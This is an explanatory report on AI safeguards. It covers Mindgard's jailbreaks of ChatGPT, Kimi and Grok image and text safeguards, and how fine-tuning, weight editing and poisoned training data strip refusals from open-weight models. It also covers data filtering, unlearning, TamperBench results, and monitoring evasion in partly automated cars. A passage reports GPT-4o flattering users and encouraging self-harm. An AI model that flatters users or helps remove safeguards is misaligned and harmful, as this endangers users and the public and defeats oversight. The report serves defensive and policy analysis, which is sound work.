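One of two problems Mindgard reported with ChatGPT's images in 2026 was that users could get sexualised images of invented and real people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard discovered the problem on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings 22 days later, on February 19. OpenAI later said it had addressed the problem. Mindgard responded that another method still worked and supplied a newly generated image as evidence.

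The other problem involved the innocent-looking prompt that produced gruesome pictures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* describes this sequence:

- In May, Mindgard reported the prompt to OpenAI and received an automated message.
- OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, in Mindgard's view, but the researchers got around the block with minor changes.
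- The BBC contacted OpenAI, which investigated and added further protections.
- Mindgard made more small changes to the prompt and said it could still get disturbing images.

Both repairs seem to have focused on the prompt, which would explain why small changes defeated them. OpenAI says it has several layers of safeguards, so it may also have checked the images, but any such checks didn't stop the ones Mindgard produced. The evidence for the last bypass comes from Mindgard, which earns money from finding such weaknesses. A few examples show that the safeguards can fail. We would need the success rate before and after each repair to tell whether OpenAI had made the images much harder to get.

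### Mindgard's report to Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, took longer to respond. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, gives these dates for 2026:

- In July, Mindgard found a jailbreak for Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm.
- On July 27, it emailed Moonshot, and it wrote again about a week later.
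- On September 12, 47 days after the first email, it described the problem on its blog but withheld essential details of the method.
- The BBC then asked Moonshot for comment. Only after that, according to Mindgard, did Moonshot contact the researchers.

Moonshot asked Mindgard for more information and said the two companies were discussing the results. It also said that its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. That may be true, but a high average refusal rate doesn't show that the model resists the particular method Mindgard reported. Garraghan said that once the jailbreak worked, Kimi would discuss any subject and even suggest other dangerous ones.

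It is less clear how much harm this could cause, because Mindgard did not show that Kimi's dangerous answers would work in practice. Mindgard was more confident that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the service's computers and connect to the internet, which might give them a base for cyberattacks. Moonshot could reduce that risk by restricting what the service's code is allowed to do, even before repairing the model's refusals. However, Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so changes to Moonshot's service would not reach copies that other people run.

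It seems reasonable that Mindgard published after 47 days of silence, since it withheld the essential details. The blog post warned customers, but the company apparently responded only after a journalist enquired. In both cases, the provider became noticeably more active when the BBC called. A provider that wants to hear about bypasses before the press does needs someone who reads the reports, replies to researchers and has the authority to start a repair.

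### When the product allows the harm

In early 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Many simply asked for them, and the product's permissive settings mattered more than clever wording. A filter can work as designed and still let such images through if the rules permit them. There is then no bypass for a researcher to report, and the provider has to change the rules or remove the feature to fix the problem.

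Grok's terms of service were still permissive in July. According to Axios, they included a warning that output could be sexual or violent if users chose certain features or used suggestive language. Mindgard found that its jailbreak prompt could produce images of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction, and Garraghan said users could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people. Grok's images were more stylised than ChatGPT's, which may make them less convincing as fakes. Axios also mentions a continuing lawsuit claiming that Grok created deepfake images of child sexual abuse.

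Warning users in the terms of service does not protect the person in the picture, who never agreed to those terms. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January 2026. The EU has since amended its AI law. The National Law Review reported in July that the amended law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material starting December 2, 2026. Providers will then no longer be free to choose whether products they sell in the EU allow such images.

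## Safeguards in models that anyone can download and modify

After Mindgard's reports, OpenAI could change ChatGPT's image safeguards for every user because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up that control.

### What the developer gives up

Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce filters or monitoring, because these are separate programs that users can leave out, and users don't need an account that the developer could suspend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that developers also cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot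 do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month.

Licence terms do little to prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence prohibits.

The remaining safeguard is the refusals the model learned in training, which come with every copy but are easy to remove. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried editing the weights of most of the models without training. Before these changes, the models typically answered fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous questions. Afterwards they answered up to 95%, and their knowledge was about the same.

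To estimate how much danger the refusals were holding back, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model's "safety gap" is the difference in its score before and after someone removes its safeguards. The score is the model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons, and the compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). If both models complied with 95% of dangerous questions, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. With refusals intact, most of the models scored below 0.05, so a test of the released versions would make the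 smallest and largest models look about equally safe.

The measure is rough because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so 0.52 probably overstates how much the smallest model could help an attacker. Any model may also know less about truly dangerous questions than about harmless ones. Fine-tuning tended to make answers to ordinary questions worse, by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the method without training had almost no such effect.

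### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version on them. The provider keeps the weights, so it can still filter, monitor and withdraw the model, but the customer's examples can change what the model refuses.

The provider can screen the training examples for harmful content. However, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks designed to pass such screening, for instance by mixing a small proportion of harmful examples into harmless data. Customers can also weaken the model's refusals by accident, since training on harmless data sometimes has that effect.

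When a customer fine-tunes a model through its provider, the provider can add safety examples to the customer's training data or repair the model afterwards. Nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy do either, so any defence for an open-weight model has to be built into the weights before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that included material related to biological threats and others on data that didn't.

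O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a cascade much like those that check chatbot traffic. It first searches for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier can then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version left out the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

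The models' lack of knowledge was difficult to measure, because someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

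O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, which took about 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.) The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, and they had withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing defences. The test stopped there, so it doesn't show when the defence would have failed.

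The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that is about $136, and an attack ten times as long would still cost less than $1,500. Computation is therefore a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of getting good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. So the defence depends on attackers lacking the documents, even if they can afford the computing. How good those documents would have to be is an open question.

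An attacker who has the right document may not need to fine-tune the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could find such papers on its own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it.

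OpenAI had less success with a milder version of this defence. For gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous content and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, most likely because important facts appear in many documents, so a model can still learn them from half the text. If so, a developer would have to remove nearly everything on a subject for filtering to work, including much that is harmless.

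Filtering training data also seems to work better at limiting what a model knows than at preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen but hardly any to be abusive. Hacking may be hard to address with filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

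Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with over 100 contributors, call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. They rely on *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper was a lead author of both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without the dangerous text is very expensive, so developers would much prefer to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call "unlearning". Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, fine-tunes the model on two sets of examples. On harmless text, it keeps the model's internal activations close to what they were. On dangerous text, it pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model can no longer use the dangerous knowledge. A refinement called latent adversarial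 training also disturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted answers, and trains the model to respond safely despite the disturbance.

These methods protect better than filtering when the model is given the dangerous information. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions about dangerous biology even when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a text containing the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtered data protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

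The main weakness of unlearning is that a little fine-tuning can reverse it. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's attacks on these defences and found that the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. At the pace of the attack on the filtered models, 300 steps would take about half an hour. The usual explanation is that the knowledge is still in the weights and fine-tuning only has to make it accessible again.

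The attacker may not even need dangerous text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. Unlearning therefore depends on the attacker doing almost no fine-tuning of any kind, which is true of someone who downloads a model only to chat with it but not of someone who adapts it for a business.

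The 10,000-step result for filtering also warrants caution, because it comes from the people who built the defence. Their comparison is fairer than most, since they attacked the rival methods in the same way. But other defences looked much worse in outside tests, and filtering could too.

### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also practise against the attacker during training. The developer looks for weights that remain safe after the attacker's best attempt to change them, and that are still useful for ordinary work. In general form, it chooses the weights θ to minimise

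L(θ) + λ × max H(a(θ)), over all attacks a in A

L(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks. A is the set of attacks the developer plans for, such as every fine-tuning run with up to 1,000 examples and 500 steps. a(θ) is the model's weights after attack a, and H measures how harmful the resulting model is. λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for safety.

Suppose one version of a model has an ordinary error of 0.2 and a harmfulness of 0.8 after the worst attack, while another has an error of 0.5 and a harmfulness of 0.3. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.8, so the developer picks the second version, which is safer but much less useful. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 0.4 and 0.575, so the developer picks the first.

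Nobody can calculate the most damage an attacker could do, because that would mean trying every possible attack. Instead, the developer repeatedly copies the model, runs a simulated attack on the copy, measures the damage, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Training is slow because it includes many of these small attacks, and the model learns to resist only attacks like the simulated ones. If the simulated attacker stops after 500 steps, a real one can continue for 5,000 or use different data.

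The best-known method of this kind is TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier tests found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

### How the defences did in TamperBench

Until recently, the developers of each defence chose their own attacks and metrics for testing it, so the results weren't comparable. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put models and defences through the same tests, which cover nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

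For each model and each kind of tampering, TamperBench tries 40 configurations, varying settings such as how fast the model learns. Another model grades the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. TamperBench reports the highest score among the configurations that reduced the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model. Without the limit, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so its advice would be of little use to an attacker.

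Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The most effective attack was usually a form of fine-tuning on examples built like jailbreaks, which had an average score of 0.84.

TAR did best of the five defences. It lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

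In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the inventors' recommended settings. None withstood all the attacks. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, no better than guessing, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD generally preserved more ability but barely changed harmfulness in the two models for which the paper gives the comparison. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

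The defences looked better against a weaker attacker, who was limited to 64 fine-tuning steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this attack, it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another model. Someone with a downloaded copy has no reason to accept such limits, but a company that sells fine-tuning can limit the steps and screen out most harmful data. These defences may therefore be more useful for closed models than for the open-weight models that inspired many of them.

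Most of the models in TamperBench have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The grades measure how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make models refuse, so their results are not evidence for or against filtering the training data.

### Measuring the danger of the modified model

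A developer that can't prevent tampering can still find out how dangerous the model would be afterwards. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

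They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Next they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

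The released version is the wrong one to test because its refusals hide what the model can do once modified. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The modified model was weaker overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both biology and cybersecurity. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by a single point, though it did about as well as o3 on a separate set run by SecureBio. The cybersecurity training achieved little. No version of the model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from general problems, such as poor time management,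 that more training in hacking would not fix.

The attack was probably not the strongest possible, because Wallace and colleagues had limited data and fairly simple tools and did not put the filtered documents back. A real attacker will also have years to work on the same weights with methods that nobody has invented yet. Even so, a developer that runs this kind of test knows far more than one that tests only refusals. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

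### Deciding on a release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the decision to two questions. Could an attacker fine-tune the model to the High level? And would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology? A fuller procedure might look like this:

1. Describe the attacker, including their skill, budget and data, and set a limit on how dangerous the modified model may be.
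2. Modify the model as that attacker would. Remove the refusals, add useful tools, train for the harmful task, and try many settings rather than one.
3. Compare the result with the limit. If it is above the limit, don't publish the weights.
4. Compare it with models that people can already download, after modifying those in the same way.
5. List everything that nobody could take back after publication, and release in stages if possible.

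OpenAI did only part of the fourth step. Its modified version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, but the unmodified version was close to existing rivals on most tests. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those rivals for harm, so they probably underestimated what the rivals could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

The third step is necessary because, with comparisons alone, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose developers accept any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Five successive releases that each add 3 points would all pass, and together they would raise the best open model's score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual rise.

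The fifth step covers more than the model. OpenAI kept private the weights of the versions it had deliberately made harmful, and O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the collection of documents that their filter had removed. That collection would have saved an attacker much of the work.

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer can start with a small group of testers, then offer the model through its own service, perhaps letting users fine-tune it, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's server, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. After full publication, watermarks and similar methods can help researchers trace modified copies but can't prevent their use.

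### The case for releasing and the case for withholding

Open weights most clearly benefit research. Hossain and colleagues could test other companies' models in ways that most providers would never allow on their own servers, and much of what is known about the weakness of trained refusals comes from work like theirs. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Open weights also let an organisation keep confidential data on its own computers, and they leave less power with a handful of companies.

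The economic evidence is thinner. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that estimate is for ordinary software. They also report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, which is a sign of programmers' interest rather than evidence of an economic gain.

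Like OpenAI's limits on cyber tools, withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already available. OpenAI's comparisons support this argument for gpt-oss, but the argument becomes weaker if every developer expects someone else to release such a model first.

The best evidence for withholding model weights comes from image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The evidence on mass-casualty attacks concerns what models could do rather than what has happened. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for it would be a mistake because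 no one can withdraw a model after its release.

Withholding a model's weights may only delay public access to its abilities. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. If that gap persists, an ability that a company restricts today could be available in a downloadable model within a year. The delay is useful mainly if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

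Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it has shown that the risks are manageable. This seems better than a general rule for or against openness, because a small model that adds nothing new is very different from a large one that crosses a dangerous threshold. However, a company that withholds a model on these grounds can't stop a competitor from publishing a similar one without testing it. The tiers would work only if most leading developers tested their models after malicious fine-tuning, and in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described such tests as uncommon.

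## Driver monitoring and age checks

Most people who defeat a safeguard in a car want to read a message or rest their arms, motives very different from those of someone who strips the refusals out of an open-weight model. They may also use the car every day, which gives them hundreds of chances to learn what its safeguards allow.

Driver monitoring matters because partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but leaves the driver responsible. If the system makes a mistake, the driver has to notice and take over, perhaps after half an hour without a problem.

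### What the car has to establish

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, thinks a partly automated car should check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the steering wheel or ready to grab it. Neither condition proves that the driver is paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so cars have to infer attention from behaviour.

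The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. It may miss a hand that rests too lightly on the wheel, and it may register a nudge from a knee. A capacitive sensor detects touch instead, so the driver doesn't have to move the wheel. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking. That requires a cabin camera that tracks the head or eyes and has a clear view of the driver's face.

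When a driver monitoring system detects inattention, it gives increasingly forceful warnings. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, began with a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. It added a tone within 15 seconds and a second tone soon afterwards. If the driver still did nothing, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Starting gently avoids startling an attentive driver, but a silent message is of little use to someone looking at a phone, so most systems add sound or vibration.

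### How testers try to deceive the monitoring

IIHS tests whether simple tricks can defeat these safeguards. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), testers cover the cabin camera, hide the driver's face, look down, and hold a foam block the size of a phone. They also check whether an object attached to the steering wheel registers as a hand. They run nearly every test three times and use the worst result.

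A system must start warning within 15 seconds of the driver looking down or taking their hands away from the wheel. It gets credit for tracking the eyes or head only if it also reacts to both a covered camera and a hidden face. This rule is sensible because drivers who don't want to be watched could otherwise disable eye tracking by taping over the camera.

For a good grade on attention reminders, the system must combine two kinds of warning, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds, and add a third or begin slowing the car within 20. In the emergency procedures, the system begins slowing the car within 35 seconds, calls for help, and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive.

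IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's ratings page, *Partial automation safeguards*, still listed only these 14 as of January 2026. IIHS adds up penalty points in seven categories and rates a system poor if its total is 50 or more. The table shows grades in four of the categories for six of the systems, with totals calculated from all seven categories.

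| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Penalty points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 | Poor |
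| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 | Poor |

The "safety features" category covers whether drivers can use the automation with their seat belt unfastened or with automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention switched off. A poor grade in this category carries a 50-point penalty, which is enough to make the overall rating poor however well the system does otherwise. Eight of the 11 systems rated poor overall had a poor grade in this category. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring, and BlueCruise would have been rated acceptable overall if it had met the safety-feature requirements.

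The headline figure of 11 out of 14 reflects more than driver monitoring. On driver monitoring alone, IIHS graded eight systems poor, four marginal, two acceptable and none good. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera, although both detected when the driver's hands left the wheel.

In every category, at least one system did well, so each requirement was achievable with the technology of the time. IIHS expected manufacturers to improve quickly, partly through software updates, and the two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall. The grades are therefore weak evidence about a car on sale in late 2026.

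### What drivers learned in a month

IIHS's tests measure how a system responds to a tester following set instructions, whereas Mueller and colleagues studied what ordinary drivers do. They lent Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers with the torque sensor, not the cabin camera.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Nearly all ended at the first, silent stage, but 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

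Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, but the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road or doing something else. The fall in escalated warnings, viewed alone, could be mistaken for an improvement in attention.

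Drivers' hand position changed even more. They had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in the first week, compared with 43% in the fourth. Combining these shares with the reminder rates suggests that reminders beginning with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles.

One possible reason is that drivers gained so little by keeping a hand on the wheel. Over the whole month, about half of the first-stage reminders appeared when the driver was already touching the wheel, apparently without turning it enough. If the rule is that drivers should keep their hands on the wheel, these reminders were false positives. A driver who follows the rule and still gets reminded may reasonably conclude that the system only requires an occasional nudge, and that the hand is free to do something else in between. IIHS president David Harkey gives much the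 same explanation in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the rest. Three of these four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in some cases within two seconds. Lockouts became rarer over the month, which suggests that most of these drivers learned from the penalty, but losing the feature until the next trip was a mild penalty for the driver who was locked out 12 times.

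The study covered only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and a single model of car, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere. The researchers analysed behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds on either side, so they don't know how distracted people were over a whole journey. They also don't know whether the new habits were more dangerous. Drivers had replaced some long lapses of attention with many short ones, which are individually less risky, but when lapses come too close together, the attention between them is of little use.

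Two studies linked Volvo's Pilot Assist to driver inattention. In the earlier one, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. In the later one, 29 volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The group that drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time, but the researchers had also begun recruiting only frequent highway drivers, so the distraction can't be attributed to the update.

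### The Autopilot recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating for almost three years. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) attributes at least 13 fatal crashes partly to misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. According to Carrier Management (2024), NHTSA concluded when it closed the investigation that the combination of a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and permissive automation had left a "critical safety gap".

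Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, a setting intended to reduce confusion about whether the car was still steering.
- The system demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
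- It suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the cabin camera was available.
- Warnings appeared in larger type and, on two models, higher on the screen.

The suspension is the part best suited to drivers like the one with 12 lockouts, because it lasts beyond the trip and depends on a history of misuse. It should have little effect on drivers who rarely let a warning escalate.

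In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, having identified 20 crashes in cars that already had it. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

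The test result is the most worrying of these findings because it suggests that a driver who blocked the camera would be warned no sooner than before the recall. The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every accident, but not whether it prevented any. To find that out, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with and without the update. If cars crashed 20 times in 500 million miles with it and 20 times in 250 million miles without it, the update may have halved the crash rate, but it may have doubled the rate if those distances were reversed. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage in both conditions, along with the numbers of warnings, suspensions and cars with the one-pull setting switched on.

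By January 28, 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach that rate. But the figure measures only installation, and the inquiry was about whether the safeguard changes what drivers do. Remote updates also make a safeguard easy to alter later. NHTSA noted that Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation, and asked why.

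By 2026, NHTSA was also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which still requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA finished the preliminary stage of its inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility on March 18, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA extended its review of FSD to about 3.2 million vehicles that month and moved it to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall.

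During the visibility inquiry, NHTSA also told Tesla it was concerned about a function that might encourage drowsy drivers to switch on FSD, although Tesla's manuals say drivers must stay attentive. Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* mentions a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the latest version would allow texting in some traffic conditions. A manufacturer can make monitoring less annoying by relaxing it, which also reduces drivers' need to evade it.

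### Three ways to check a user's age

Chatbots and companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, face a similar problem when some content or features are for adults only. A teenager who wants them has a reason to get past the age check every time it appears. Many adults do too, because they may not want to identify themselves to a company that stores their private conversations.

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. It collects very little information and hardly ever blocks an adult, but it misses minors who lie about their age. It may still be useful for setting sensible defaults for children who answer honestly.

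Age estimation infers a user's age from evidence other than the age they state. One version analyses behaviour, such as the subjects someone discusses and how they write about them. OpenAI's limits for minors depend partly on predicted age. Behavioural estimation needs no new documents and can continue for as long as the account is in use, but it analyses conversations for a purpose the user may not expect. It also has little data when the account is new. The other version estimates age from a photograph or short video of the face, which gives an immediate result but requires the user to share their image.

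A document check uses a passport or other official record, and is usually the most accurate method near a legal threshold because the record contains a date of birth. However, it discloses the user's name and often more, excludes people who have no suitable document, and creates a collection of records that would be valuable to thieves. It also doesn't establish the age of the person holding the phone unless the service checks that the document belongs to them.

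### Where to put the pass mark

The trade-off near 18 is clearest in face estimation. Suppose the estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within three years of the true age. The service admits people whose estimated age reaches a pass mark and sends everyone else to a document check.

| Pass mark (estimated age) | 17-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds sent to a document check | 30-year-olds sent to a document check |
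|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | almost none |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |

With the pass mark at 18, more than a third of 17-year-olds get in. Raising it to 25 keeps out nearly all of them, but almost every 20-year-old then has to produce a document, so for young adults the supposedly private method only adds a step before a document check. An average error rate across all adults would largely hide that most of the inconvenience falls on those closest to 18, just as an average refusal rate hides how often a filter blocks chemists.

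Allowing retries weakens the check. At a pass mark of 21, a 17-year-old who could try three times would pass about 25% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who looks young in one photograph tends to look young in the next, but different lighting could still change the result. A service should limit the number of attempts and avoid accepting the best one.

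As with content filters, a larger share of the flags from behavioural estimates are wrong when the cases they look for are rare. For example, a system might correctly flag 90% of minors and wrongly flag 5% of adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults. On a product for office workers, where only 20 of every 1,000 users are minors, it would flag 18 minors and 49 adults.

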